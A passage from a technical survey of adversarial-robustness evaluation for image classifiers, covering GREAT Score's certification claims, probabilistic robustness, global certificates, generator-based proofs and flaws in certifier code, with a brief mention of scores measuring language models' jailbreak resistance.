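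Turning a margin into a distance requires a limit on how fast the classifier's confidences can change as the pixels change. A Lipschitz constant L is such a limit. If no class's confidence can change by more than L per unit of distance, a margin above 2Lε rules out any change of label within ε. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) proves, with no assumption about the classifier, that a label can flip only if the class scores move enough to close the margin, but relating that movement to the size of the change in the image requires a Lipschitz constant. In the one-number example L is enormous, so a margin of 1 rules out label changes only within a tiny distance. The proof in *GREAT Score* starts from an earlier bound that divides the margin by a Lipschitz constant, but then leaves the constant out.

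Calibration shows the same problem. It raised the Gowal network's score from 0.124 to 1.116 without changing the order of the classes for any image, so the network's decisions, boundary and true mean distance stayed the same. With a softmax output and a temperature close to zero, every correctly classified image scores almost 1.25, so any network can reach about 1.25 times its accuracy. The undefended CIFAR-10 network of Salvatore and colleagues, which failed on every attacked image, could therefore score 1.19, higher than the calibrated scores of eight of the 17 robust networks.

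Li, Chen and Ho checked their bound by attacking 20 generated images, and found that every successful change was larger than the local score. This can't confirm a lower bound, because the attack may have missed smaller changes. They also tested only one network, which was very robust.

The paper's own figures may contradict the bound. In the workshop version, the Carlini–Wagner attack fooled the 17 networks with changes that averaged between 0.55 and 0.65. The calibrated scores published later range from 0.909 to 1.216. If the attack succeeded on every image and the early averages are correct, none of those scores can be a lower bound. The later version reports much longer attack distances, from 1.08 to 1.94, which exceed the calibrated scores. It used 200 attack steps instead of 100 and half the learning rate, but these changes seem unlikely to double or triple the distances. The images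 were probably the same, since 14 of the 17 uncalibrated scores are identical in the two versions.

As of December 2026, no one seems to have published a critique of the proof, and the project page still calls the score a certified lower bound.

### How many images does it take?

A second theorem in *GREAT Score* concerns sampling error. It states that the average over n images is within ε of the true average with probability at least 1 − δ if

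n ≥ 32e · ln(2/δ) / ε²

where e is 2.718… and δ now stands for the permitted chance of failure. An error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence would take about 32,100 images. With the 500 images used in the experiments, the theorem guarantees an error of at most 0.80, which is more than the highest uncalibrated score.

This problem is in the theorem, not the experiments. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on the sampling error of an average of bounded values, gives an error of about 0.08 for 500 images at the same confidence. An error of 0.1 needs only 290 images. The experiments can therefore separate Rebuffi_extra (0.507) from Sehwag_R18 (0.236), but not reliably from Gowal_extra (0.534).

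### Networks that trained on generated images

A test on generated images might favour networks trained on generated images. According to the workshop version, six of the 17 networks were trained on images from a diffusion model. All six rank higher under AutoAttack on StyleGAN2 images than on real ones. Rebuffi_70_ddpm moves from third place to first, with 90.6%, and Sehwag_R18 from 11th to fourth. Gowal_extra, which was trained with extra real images, drops from second to 11th.

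Gowal_extra and Rebuffi_70_ddpm are within about 0.1 points of each other in accuracy on real images, but Rebuffi_70_ddpm, which trained on generated images, is 5 points ahead on StyleGAN2 images. Gowal and Sehwag_R18 are also level on real images, but their gap on StyleGAN2 images is 2.2 points, or 11 images out of 500, which could be chance.

The average gains weaken the case further. Every network has higher robust accuracy on the StyleGAN2 images than on real ones. The gain averages 11.6 points for the six networks trained with generated images, 12.4 for the six trained with no extra images and 8.0 for the five trained with extra real images. Much of the reordering therefore comes from the smaller gain in the last group. Extra real images may help most on real test images, and some of these networks were already so accurate that they had less to gain.

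The bias is possible but unproven, and it would affect any attack on generated images as much as it would affect the GREAT Score. None of the six networks ranks higher by the uncalibrated GREAT Score than on RobustBench. To test for the bias directly, one could train two otherwise identical networks, one with extra real images and one with the same number of generated images, and evaluate both on images from several generators.

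### Auditing face-recognition services

Without the guarantee, the GREAT Score is an average confidence margin that counts errors as zero. It can still be useful for a first, low-compute comparison of adversarially trained networks, because their confidence is probably a better indicator of distance to an error than that of ordinary networks. A high score is not evidence of robustness for networks that nobody has attacked.

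It can also reveal differences between groups of images. Li, Chen and Ho generated 500 faces for each of four groups and sent them to six services that classify faces as male or female:

| Service | Old | Young | With glasses | Without glasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BetaFace | 0.950 | 0.662 | 0.547 | 0.973 |
| Inferdo | 0.707 | 0.487 | 0.458 | 0.669 |
| ARSA-Technology | 1.033 | 0.958 | 0.739 | 1.082 |
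| DeepFace | 0.979 | 0.774 | 0.763 | 0.969 |
| Baidu | 1.097 | 1.029 | 0.931 | 1.134 |
| Luxand | 1.091 | 0.912 | 0.673 | 1.010 |

All six services score lower on faces with glasses than on faces without, and lower on young faces than on old ones. Comparing groups within one service is safer than comparing services, because each service may scale its confidences differently. The intended labels came from another classifier, and if it made more mistakes on faces with glasses, all six services would appear worse on them.

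To check the result, Li, Chen and Ho ran Square Attack on DeepFace, with 100 queries per image and an L2 radius of 2. Accuracy under attack was 65.8% for faces with glasses and 89.0% for those without, and 72.6% for young faces and 84.4% for old ones. In each pair, the group with the lower accuracy also had the lower GREAT Score. Accuracies for the unaltered faces aren't given alongside these figures, so we can't tell how much of each difference comes from the attack.

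### Later versions of the score

Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026), in *GF-Score*, calculate the GREAT Score separately for each class. "Cat" was the weakest class in 76% of the same 17 CIFAR-10 networks, and "automobile" was the strongest in ten. The gap between the best and worst class tended to be wider in networks with higher overall scores. This may be partly arithmetic, because the gap is an absolute difference and a network with low scores in every class cannot have a large one.

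Shah and colleagues also remove the attack from calibration. They choose the temperature that makes the ranking of networks by score best match their ranking by clean accuracy, and report rank correlations with RobustBench of 0.871 on CIFAR-10 and 1.000 on the five ImageNet networks. These correlations would show that the margin contributes something only if they were higher than the correlation between RobustBench and clean accuracy alone. The paper repeats the claim of a certified lower bound and extends it to each class, so the counterexample applies to this paper too.

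*Retention Score* (Li, Chen and Ho, 2024), by the original team, adapts the method to vision-language models, which take an image and a text prompt and reply in text. It measures resistance to jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to produce harmful replies. A second model judges how likely each reply is to be toxic. The score for a reply is the probability that it is harmless minus the probability that it is toxic, set to zero if negative and multiplied by √(π/2). One version averages these scores over generated variants of an image, and the other over paraphrases of a prompt.

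They compared the scores with actual attacks on three open models:

| Model | Image score | Image attack succeeds | Text score | Text attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.577 | 42.5% | 0.207 | 46.1% |
| InstructBLIP | 0.513 | 50.0% | 0.164 | 84.5% |
| LLaVA | 0.243 | 58.4% | 0.342 | 9.4% |

In both cases, a higher score goes with fewer successful attacks. But with only three models, a random order would match perfectly one time in six. The pattern also does not hold within LLaVA, where pictures of men had both the lowest score (0.197) and the lowest attack success rate (52.2%) of four groups of generated faces.

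The image score also rose as the safety setting of Gemini Pro Vision, a 2023 Google model, became stricter, from 0.247 with no blocking to 1.245 with the strictest blocking. Li and colleagues counted a blocked request as having zero toxicity, so stricter blocking raises the score almost by definition. Computing the score was 2 to 30 times faster than running attacks, a smaller speed-up than for classifiers. The proof again bounds the effect of shifting the generator's latent code and then applies that bound to a shift of the pixels.

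In *GRE Score*, Li, Chen and Ho (2026) extend the approach to text-only language models, using the margin in refusal scores on generated text. For eight models, they report rankings consistent with those from an attack-based benchmark, in a fifth to an eighth of the time. They also describe the score as a robustness certificate.

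## Probabilistic robustness: how many perturbations do harm

A robust-accuracy test counts an image as a failure whether the norm ball contains one harmful perturbation or billions. Probabilistic robustness is the share of random perturbations that leave the prediction correct, so it reflects how common harmful perturbations are.

### From one image to many

For a classifier f and an image x with label y, the probabilistic robustness is

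PR(x) = P( f(x + δ) = y ),

where δ is a random perturbation. The evaluator chooses its distribution, often a uniform one over a norm ball. If 30 out of 1,000 random perturbations cause an error, the estimate is 0.97. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, uses a slightly different version, in which the prediction has to stay the same but need not be correct.

Averaging PR(x) over all images gives the expected accuracy on randomly perturbed images. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, instead set a tolerance ρ and count the images that withstand at least a share 1 − ρ of perturbations:

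ProbAcc(ρ) = P( PR(x) ≥ 1 − ρ )

Suppose one classifier fails on 1% of the perturbations of every image, and another fails on every perturbation of 1% of the images and on none of the rest. Both have an average accuracy of 99% over the perturbations. If an image counts as robust only when at most 0.1% of its perturbations cause an error, the first classifier scores 0% and the second 99%.

The tolerance ρ sets where the measure falls between average-case and worst-case robustness. At ρ = 0, an image passes only if errors have zero probability, which in practice is close to what robust accuracy requires. A larger ρ allows rare errors. True robust accuracy can't exceed either probabilistic score for the same ball, because a network that is right everywhere in the ball is also right at random points in it.

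### How far the two can part

Suppose a linear classifier takes CIFAR-10-sized images, which have 3,072 values, and one image lies at an L2 distance of 0.1 from the decision boundary. An attacker who may change the image by up to 0.5 can cross the boundary by moving straight towards it, so the worst perturbation always succeeds.

A perturbation of length 0.5 in a random direction barely moves the image towards the boundary. Its component towards the boundary has a standard deviation of 0.5/√3072, or about 0.009, and crossing the boundary takes about 11 standard deviations. The probability of crossing it is the share of the surface of a sphere of radius 0.5 around the image that lies beyond the boundary, about 2 × 10⁻²⁹. Robust accuracy therefore counts this image as a failure even though its probabilistic robustness is almost exactly 1.

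The same geometry shows why probabilistic robustness is easier to achieve. A classifier needs a margin of 0.5 to withstand every perturbation of length 0.5, but a margin of only 0.021 to withstand 99% of them. Robey and colleagues studied the best linear classifiers for two classes with bell-shaped distributions. For any fixed tolerance above zero, the accuracy lost to robustness shrinks towards zero as the number of dimensions grows, but this doesn't happen when the tolerance is exactly zero. They conclude that worst-case training sacrifices accuracy to protect against a few rare events. But an attacker can cross a margin of 0.021 with a perturbation 24 times smaller than the 0.5 limit.

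### Estimating rare failures

Plain sampling can't estimate such small probabilities. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, adapted multi-level splitting, a technique that dates from 1951. It breaks one very rare event into a chain of fairly common ones. Let s be the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the original class, so that an error means s ≥ 0. The method works as follows:

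1. Draw 10,000 random perturbations and compute s for each.
2. Set a level that the top 10% reach.
3. Discard the rest and copy the survivors until there are 10,000 again.
4. Move each copy in many small random steps, rejecting any step that leaves the ball or takes s below the level. This spreads the copies out.
5. Return to step 2 with the new perturbations, and stop when the level reaches zero.

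The estimate is the product of the shares that passed each level. With six levels at 10% and a final share of 30%, it is 0.1⁶ × 0.3, or 3 × 10⁻⁷. The linear example would take 28 levels at 10% and a final share of about 20%. With 1,000 small steps per copy, it would take fewer than 300 million runs of the classifier, whereas plain sampling would need more than 10²⁹.

If the ball contains no errors, the level never reaches zero, so the method stops and reports an estimate of zero once the running estimate falls below a preset minimum (about 10⁻¹⁰⁹ in one experiment). An estimate of zero therefore does not prove that the ball contains no errors.

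Webb and colleagues tested multi-level splitting on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Exact verification had already settled 500 properties, and 172 of them had counterexamples. Multi-level splitting found a counterexample for all 172 in about three seconds per property. Plain sampling with 10¹⁰ draws took about three minutes per property and missed eight. Neither method reported a false counterexample for the other 328.

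They also tracked an MNIST network while training it to be provably robust at radii up to 0.1. On 50 test digits, errors at radius 0.2 became rarer as training continued. At radius 0.3, errors became rarer for about 20 passes through the training data, then more common again.

The method is slow for large test sets. On a CIFAR-100 network with about two million weights, testing one image at one radius took 5 to 15 minutes. Zhao lists later estimators that use gradients to search faster, and others that combine plain sampling with a limit on the sampling error. The second approach can also certify whole distributions of inputs.

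### Training against most perturbations

Robey and colleagues wanted to train a network to minimise the loss that only a fraction ρ of perturbations exceed. This loss is hard to optimise directly, so they minimised an upper bound on it, the average loss over the worst fraction ρ of perturbations. In finance, this average is called conditional value-at-risk (CVaR). With 20 random perturbations per image and ρ = 0.1, the network in effect learns from the two with the highest losses.

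The table compares this method with ordinary and adversarial training. The perturbations are drawn uniformly from an L∞ ball of radius 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for the other datasets. The last column gives the share of images that withstand at least 99% of these perturbations.

| Dataset | Training | Clean | Under PGD | ProbAcc(0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 94.38% | 1.25% | 79.17% |
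| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial (PGD) | 84.38% | 47.07% | 82.32% |
| CIFAR-10 | CVaR | 93.82% | 0.71% | 88.55% |
| SVHN | Ordinary | 94.44% | 2.72% | 89.42% |
| SVHN | Adversarial (PGD) | 91.19% | 44.89% | 83.82% |
| SVHN | CVaR | 95.00% | 3.11% | 91.74% |
| MNIST | Ordinary | 99.37% | 0.01% | 96.66% |
| MNIST | Adversarial (PGD) | 99.16% | 94.45% | 98.34% |
| MNIST | CVaR | 99.32% | 26.03% | 98.54% |

CVaR training has the highest probabilistic score on all three datasets and loses almost no clean accuracy, but on CIFAR-10 and SVHN it gives no useful protection against PGD. The paper reports a lead of more than six points over every other method on CIFAR-10, but its table shows a lead of 5.65 points over the closest one, a variant of adversarial training that scored 82.90%.

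### PRBench

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is the first benchmark for probabilistic robustness. It covers 229 networks across ten architectures and seven datasets. The paper counts 13 training methods, but the groups it lists add up to 12: ordinary training, six kinds of adversarial training, training on three kinds of random noise, CVaR, and a hybrid called AT-PR. AT-PR runs PGD from several starting points and trains on the error that lies deepest inside a misclassified region, because a wide region of errors contains more random perturbations than a narrow one.

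For each network, the benchmark reports clean accuracy, accuracy under several attacks, both probabilistic scores, training time and the gap between training and test results. The table shows some results for one architecture on CIFAR-10, again with uniform noise at 8/255. KL-PGD, a new variant of adversarial training, searches for the perturbation that most shifts the network's predicted probabilities, then trains the network on the perturbed input with the ordinary loss.

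| Training | Clean | AutoAttack | ProbAcc(0.01), correctly classified images | ProbAcc(0.01), all images | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 0.0% | 89.82% | 85.2% | 3 |
| Uniform noise | 94.17% | 0.0% | 94.90% | 89.4% | 3 |
| CVaR | 89.91% | 0.0% | 92.56% | 83.2% | 61 |
| AT-PR | 86.35% | 44.01% | 98.24% | 84.8% | 160 |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.83% | 46.34% | 98.01% | 82.2% | 30 |
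| Adversarial (TRADES) | 83.34% | 48.99% | 98.22% | 81.9% | 25 |
| Adversarial (KL-PGD) | 87.55% | 44.77% | 98.14% | 85.9% | 27 |

The paper mainly finds that adversarial training improves probabilistic robustness as a by-product. AutoAttack fools the PGD-trained network on about 45% of the images the network normally classifies correctly, but random perturbations in the same ball cause an error only 0.37% of the time. The paper suggests, as a deliberately bold hypothesis, that there may be little practical need for separate methods to train probabilistic robustness.

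That conclusion depends on which images are scored. PRBench measures probabilistic robustness only on images that the network classifies correctly without noise, and treats Robey and colleagues' inclusion of other images as a likely mistake. It argues that a network can't be robust on an image it already gets wrong. But ProbAcc requires the correct label, so a misclassified image normally counts as a failure. The fifth column counts these images as failures by multiplying the fourth column by clean accuracy. The PGD network then falls below the ordinary one, and the network trained on plain uniform noise ranks first.

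Noise training also does about as well here as CVaR did in its original paper, and it takes a twentieth of the computing time that CVaR takes in PRBench. CVaR takes twice as long as PGD training, although its inventors describe it as needing considerably less computation. The CVaR network's accuracy is 33.45% under 20 steps of PGD but zero under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which suggests that the PGD result reflects gradient masking rather than real robustness.

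Adversarial training has a clearer advantage when the noise is stronger than in training. At radius 0.12, nearly four times the training radius, the average probabilistic robustness on correctly classified images is 47.1% for the ordinary network, 70.5% for the network trained on uniform noise and 94.9% for the PGD network. Over all images, the averages are roughly 45%, 66% and 80%, and a network trained on Gaussian noise also reaches about 80%.

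The benchmark draws only 100 perturbations per image, so an image that fails on 2% of perturbations, twice the tolerance, still has a 40% chance of passing at ρ = 0.01. It also reports that the PGD network's average probabilistic robustness is 11.4 points higher on training images than on test images. The same table gives a test score of 99.63%, so the training score would have to exceed 100%. The reported gaps between training and test scores probably include misclassified images, in which case they largely reflect ordinary overfitting.

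### Probabilistic adversarial training

*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, September 2026) challenges the idea that ordinary adversarial training is enough. Its method generates training examples with a search that adds random noise at every step, which produces a spread of harmful images around the original instead of the single worst one. It then gives images with very high losses slightly less weight in training.

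The paper justifies its method with a lower bound on probabilistic robustness, written in terms of the divergence between two distributions. After simplification, the bound shows that the chance of an error is at most the average loss under random noise divided by ln 2, or 0.69. This holds because a wrong prediction means that the network gives the correct class a probability of at most one half, and so has a loss of at least ln 2. If the average loss is 0.01, at most 1.4% of perturbations cause errors. Maximising the bound amounts to training on random noise, and the paper's convergence theorem leads to the same objective. The practical algorithm departs from this objective because its weights are too weak to cancel its bias toward harmful images.

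The results show a trade of worst-case robustness for probabilistic robustness:

| Dataset and network | Training | Clean | Under PGD | Probabilistic robustness, noise scale 0.1 | Noise scale 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | PGD | 82.00% | 45.80% | 95.26% | 77.03% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Probabilistic | 82.44% | 32.53% | 95.53% | 80.62% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-50-2 | PGD | 49.55% | 24.04% | 92.06% | 58.99% |
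| CIFAR-100, WRN-50-2 | Probabilistic | 49.95% | 17.26% | 92.28% | 67.12% |

The gain is negligible at the smaller noise scale. At the larger scale, the method outperforms every other method in the paper on all four combinations of dataset and network, and would still do so if misclassified images counted as failures. However, the paper doesn't compare it with training on random noise, which is the relevant comparison given the theory.

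The paper attributes much of the gain to the weighting. Removing it lowered the CIFAR-100 score in the last row from 67.12% to 63.98% but made no difference on the smaller CIFAR-100 network. At the paper's example setting, an image with a loss of 10 still gets 99% of the weight of an image with no loss, so it is hard to see how the weighting could matter much. Accuracy under PGD is about as low without the weighting, which suggests that the noisy search causes most of the trade-off.

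### Random disturbance or attack?

Supporters argue that most systems face chance disturbances more often than attackers. Webb and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, whose vision network will almost certainly never be perfectly robust, so the manufacturer needs to know whether the risk of failure is acceptably low. Zhao links worst-case robustness to security and probabilistic robustness to safety, where engineers already work with limits on failure rates. Supporters also point out that worst-case training lowers clean accuracy, by ten points in the CIFAR-10 comparison by Robey and colleagues.

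The objection is that an attacker doesn't draw perturbations at random. Webb and colleagues accept this and say the distance to the nearest error may matter more when the adversary is effective.

Even without an attacker, the score depends on the chosen distribution of perturbations. In PRBench, the ordinary network's average robustness at radius 0.12 drops from 47.1% to 30.6% when Gaussian noise replaces uniform noise. Both kinds change each pixel independently, unlike blur, fog or a shifted camera. Zhao cites two studies that use rotations and shifts, but most work in the field uses pixel noise. A failure rate measured with pixel noise applies to a car or a scanner only if the disturbances it encounters resemble that noise.

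The supporters' case is also a reason to count misclassified images, because a user who faces only random noise suffers from every error, whatever its cause. With uniform noise at 8/255, the PGD-trained network in PRBench is wrong about 16% of the time and the noise-trained one about 7%. That user is better off with the noise-trained network, even though AutoAttack reduces its accuracy to zero.

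## Guarantees over a whole input region

A proof of local robustness covers only the neighbourhood of one image. Several teams have tried to extend such guarantees to much larger regions, up to the set of all possible inputs.

No useful classifier can be robust at every input, as the picture of a 3 fading into an 8 showed. The same is true within any smaller connected region (one where a path inside the region joins any two inputs) that contains inputs with different labels. A global guarantee therefore has to be limited in some way. It can cover only confident predictions, let the classifier abstain near the decision boundary, or cover only meaningful inputs, in the hope that the boundary runs through the gaps between them.

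### Lipschitz bounds and abstention

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, let the classifier abstain. They write ⊥ for "no answer" and call a classifier F ε-globally robust if

for all x₁ and x₂ with ‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ ε, F(x₁) = F(x₂) or at least one of the two is ⊥.

The classifier then abstains in a strip at least ε wide between any two regions with different labels. A classifier that always abstains also meets this definition, so the guarantee is useful only together with verified accuracy, the share of test images that get a correct and certified answer.

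The method needs a Lipschitz constant Kᵢ for each class, an upper limit on how much the score yᵢ can change per unit of L2 distance. If class j has the highest score, the network also computes

y⊥ = the largest value of yᵢ + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ)ε among the other classes i

and abstains if y⊥ exceeds yⱼ. Suppose "cat" scores 5, "dog" scores 3 and both constants are 2. Within a distance of 0.3, "cat" can lose at most 0.6 and "dog" can gain at most 0.6. So y⊥ is 4.2 and the answer "cat" stands. At ε = 0.6, y⊥ is 5.4 and the network abstains.

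Running this check at radius ε/2 gives global robustness at ε. If two inputs within ε of each other got different labels, the point halfway between them would be within ε/2 of both and would have to get both labels, which is impossible.

Leino and colleagues bound the constants by multiplying together the largest factor by which each layer can stretch a vector. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network the bound exceeded ten million, so a lead of 10 in the scores would certify a radius of about one millionth. Their training method treats ⊥ as an extra class that is never correct. This penalises large constants and lowered the bound to 15.8. They also prove that if bounds computed near each image can certify a finite set of images, some classifier exists that certifies them all with a single global bound, though training may not find it.

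| Dataset and L2 radius | Training | Clean | Under PGD | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | Ordinary | 99.2% | 96.9% | 0.0% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | With abstention | 99.0% | 97.8% | 95.7% |
| MNIST, 1.58 | Ordinary | 99.0% | 45.4% | 0.0% |
| MNIST, 1.58 | With abstention | 97.0% | 81.9% | 62.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.14 | Ordinary | 85.7% | 31.9% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.14 | With abstention | 77.0% | 69.2% | 58.4% |
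| Tiny ImageNet, 0.14 | Ordinary | 35.9% | 19.4% | 0.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 0.14 | With abstention | 35.5% | 32.3% | 22.4% |

True robust accuracy lies between the last two columns. A network without a certificate isn't necessarily fragile, since PGD fooled the one in the first row on only about 2% of the digits. The CIFAR-10 radius is less than a third of the 0.5 that RobustBench uses for L2.

Certification is very fast because the constants apply to every input and the evaluator computes them only once. Certifying all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images took 0.4 seconds, compared with more than ten hours for randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of each image and gives only a statistical guarantee. Training is slower. It takes about an hour and a half (800 passes through the data at about seven seconds each), compared with under four minutes for the ordinary network. The largest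 task tested was Tiny ImageNet. The bound is too loose to be useful for L∞, the norm used in most work on adversarial training.

### Searching all inputs at once

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen leave the classifier unchanged and count only confident predictions. They measure confidence as the highest class score minus the second highest. A classifier is δ-globally robust for class c if

for every input x that it assigns to c with a confidence of at least δ, no permitted perturbation changes the label.

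A lower δ means the guarantee covers more inputs. The verifier, VHAGaR, looks for the lowest δ for which the guarantee holds. The perturbation can be an L∞ change, but also a change in brightness or contrast, a black square, an altered patch, a shift or a rotation.

VHAGaR sets up an optimisation problem with two copies of the network, one for an unknown image and one for its perturbed version. Each pixel is a variable, and each neuron adds a yes-or-no variable for whether it is active. A solver then searches for the most confident prediction that the perturbation can still overturn. Any prediction with higher confidence is safe from that perturbation. The solver keeps upper and lower bounds on this confidence, so stopping it early still leaves a valid range. To speed up the search, VHAGaR first attacks 10,000 inputs together to get a good starting value. It also identifies neurons that the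 perturbation can't affect or can push in only one direction.

Even so, the computation required rises steeply with the number of neurons. *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2021) notes that exact certification is NP-complete even around a single input, so most certifiers use methods that sometimes fail to certify a robust input. VHAGaR was tested on networks of up to 2,077 neurons, with a time limit of three hours for each pair of original and target class. Ten classes make 90 such pairs.

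The exhaustive search finds errors that sampling misses. On one MNIST network, with L∞ changes of up to 0.1, a search around 70,000 dataset images overturned predictions made with up to 42% of the highest confidence the network can reach on any input. The exhaustive search overturned predictions made with 80% of that maximum. (Both figures are averages over pairs of classes.) On two other MNIST networks, shifts of one to three pixels in each direction could overturn predictions made with 93% and 99% of the maximum confidence. But VHAGaR searches noise as well as digits, so the images behind these figures may not be recognizable.

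### Certificates from samples

To restrict the claim to meaningful inputs, an evaluator needs a source of them. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, use a probabilistic program, a generator whose structure an expert writes down and whose probabilities come from training examples. Theirs draws handwritten characters in 50 classes. They measure

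R(t) = the share of generated images for which at most a share t of random perturbations change the label.

This is close to the ProbAcc score of Robey and colleagues, except that it uses generated images and the label only has to stay the same.

Their framework guarantees an estimate within a chosen error of the true value, at a chosen level of confidence. By Hoeffding's inequality, keeping the error to at most one percentage point with 99% confidence requires about 26,500 images. Multi-level splitting, which estimates very rare failures, took over 100 seconds per image, so testing that many would take about a month. Li, Zhao and colleagues therefore ran it on 60 images and fitted a line that predicts the result from 200 ordinary random perturbations. This shortcut let them cover 800 images in under two hours. For one of the most accurate classifiers of these characters, R(t) was 95.0% at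 t = 10⁻⁵, 86.4% at 10⁻¹⁰ and 73.5% at 10⁻¹⁵. These estimates are not certified, because the guarantee covers sampling error but not errors in the fitted line.

Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025), in *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, return to the distance to the nearest change of label. They call a classifier approximately globally robust if

P( rob(X) < ρ, given that conf(X) ≥ κ ) < ε,

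where X is a random input, rob(X) is that distance and conf(X) is the softmax confidence. In words, few inputs with a confidence of at least κ are closer than ρ to a change of label.

A plot can show each sampled image as a point, positioned by its confidence and distance. Any counterexamples to a given claim fall in one corner, where confidence is high and distance is short. If a large sample leaves that corner empty, few inputs can belong there. The argument uses only these two numbers per image, so the required sample size doesn't depend on the number of pixels, the number of classes or the size of the network. With 989,534 images, one can be 99.5% sure that every empty corner holds less than one in 10,000 of all inputs. For a single corner chosen in advance, about 53,000 images would be enough. The larger sample covers all combinations of κ and ρ at once, so the evaluator can read off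 a distance for each level of confidence. The GREAT Score also converts confidence into distance, but it uses a fixed factor, whereas Blohm and colleagues use measurements.

The certificate's meaning depends on the method used to measure the distance. PGD may miss the nearest error, so a certificate based on it means only that PGD would rarely find an error closer than ρ. The largest network measured with PGD had 9.5 million weights, and a run took up to about five hours. The alternative, a program called auto_LiRPA, proves a lower limit on the distance. The team used it on MNIST networks with up to 1.7 million weights and a smaller sample of 31,635 images, and the largest network took about four hours.

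The theorem also assumes independent draws from the real data. In the experiments, the sample consisted of validation images with added Gaussian noise. Blohm and colleagues prove a version for samples from a different distribution, in which the bound on the failure rate grows from ε/p to

(ε + Λ) / (p − Λ),

where p is the smallest share of inputs that must reach the confidence level and Λ is the total variation distance between the two distributions. In the PGD experiments, ε was 0.0001 and p was 0.01, which gives a failure rate below 1% if Λ is zero. If Λ is 0.001, the bound is 12%, and at 0.005 it exceeds 100% and says nothing. Noisy copies of images are probably much further from the real data than that.

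In practice, the certificates were more reliable than this suggests. When the team compared them with real test images, 211 of 230 runs were consistent with the guarantee. But the guarantee allows exceptions, and an attacker who can choose the input can look for them.

### Proofs through a generator

One can also define the region as a set of latent codes and prove a property of every image generated from them. *Robustness Certification of Generative Models* (Mirman, Gehr and Vechev, 2020) does this for a straight line between two codes. In one example, the two codes represent a photograph of a face and its mirror image, and the images generated along the line show the head gradually turning.

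Most verifiers enclose the images in a convex region, which contains every point between any two of its points. That includes the pixel average of the two faces, a meaningless overlay of both, and the convex methods in the comparison proved nothing. The new verifier, ApproxLine, follows the line through the generator and the classifier layer by layer. The line bends wherever a neuron switches on or off, so it splits into more and more pieces. Tracking every piece often exhausted the graphics card's memory. ApproxLine replaces groups of short neighbouring pieces with boxes that contain them, which loses precision but can't cause it to miss an error.

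The method also records the share of the original line that each piece or box represents. Suppose a box representing 60% of the line lies entirely on one side of the decision boundary, and a piece representing the other 40% crosses it. Then at least 60% of the images on the line get the same label. These limits are certain, unlike estimates from random sampling.

Mirman and colleagues applied this to a generator and an attribute detector with nearly 100,000 neurons in total, far more than VHAGaR can handle. On average, the upper and lower limits were less than 0.002 apart after under 30 seconds. For the turning head, they proved that 32 of the 40 CelebA attributes stayed the same along the whole line. When they added a moustache to a face, they proved that 30 attributes stayed the same and that "no beard" kept its value for between 83.522% and 83.528% of the line.

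These proofs cover very little of the space. The codes had 32 or 64 entries, and each proof covers only a line through that space, not the codes just beside it. Fijalkow and Gupta's definition requires the label to hold throughout a ball around the code.

These guarantees also don't directly cover real photographs, because the line starts from a reconstruction of the photograph. Buzhinsky and colleagues found that reconstructions can differ from the original far more than a pixel attack does. If an attribute changes along the line, either the detector has made a mistake or the generator has really changed the face. Mirman and colleagues acknowledge that testing either network requires trusting the other, and that otherwise the proof shows only how far the two agree.

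*Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (2023) extends the approach to other certifiers by joining the generator and the classifier into one network. It proves that the result is sound only if the certifier is sound and the line contains the codes of all the altered images the claim covers. A photograph the generator can't produce has no code.

### Flaws in certifier code

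A certificate is only as reliable as the program that issues it. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, examined the code that Leino and colleagues had published and found three faults that produce false certificates:

- The program finds each layer's stretch factor by applying the layer to a vector repeatedly and rescaling the vector each time. To avoid dividing by zero, it adds 10⁻⁹ to the vector's length, which makes the factor too small if the weights are small.
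- If all class scores are equal, the program certifies the answer at any radius, although the input is exactly on the decision boundary.
- With extremely small weights, rounding can reduce the Lipschitz constants to zero, and the program then certifies everything.

To exploit the first fault, Tobler and colleagues took an ordinary MNIST network and repeatedly halved the weights in its second-to-last layer while doubling those in the last. The two changes cancel out, so the network stays about as fragile as before. But the program reported a verified accuracy of 98.42% at L2 radius 1.58, compared with 62.8% for the networks built for certification. They found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified digits.

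The method for finding stretch factors has a deeper problem, because it approaches the true factor from below. Stopping it early gives a factor that is too small, so the certificate overstates the classifier's robustness. The replacement uses Gram iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a matrix by its own transpose and approaches the factor from above, so stopping early only lowers the robustness that can be certified. Tobler and colleagues wrote the replacement in Dafny, a programming language with a verifier that checks code against a formal specification, and used exact fractions to avoid rounding errors.

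On an MNIST network with eight hidden layers, the verified program took 17 minutes to compute the constants and gave a verified accuracy of 95.40% at radius 0.3. The old program's figure was 0.01 points higher, and the difference was 0.03 points on Fashion-MNIST and 0.22 points on CIFAR-10. The faults therefore seem to matter little for networks trained in good faith, but a lot for networks from an untrusted source. The fault with equal scores is an exception, because an attacker can exploit it on an honestly trained network by searching for a suitable input.

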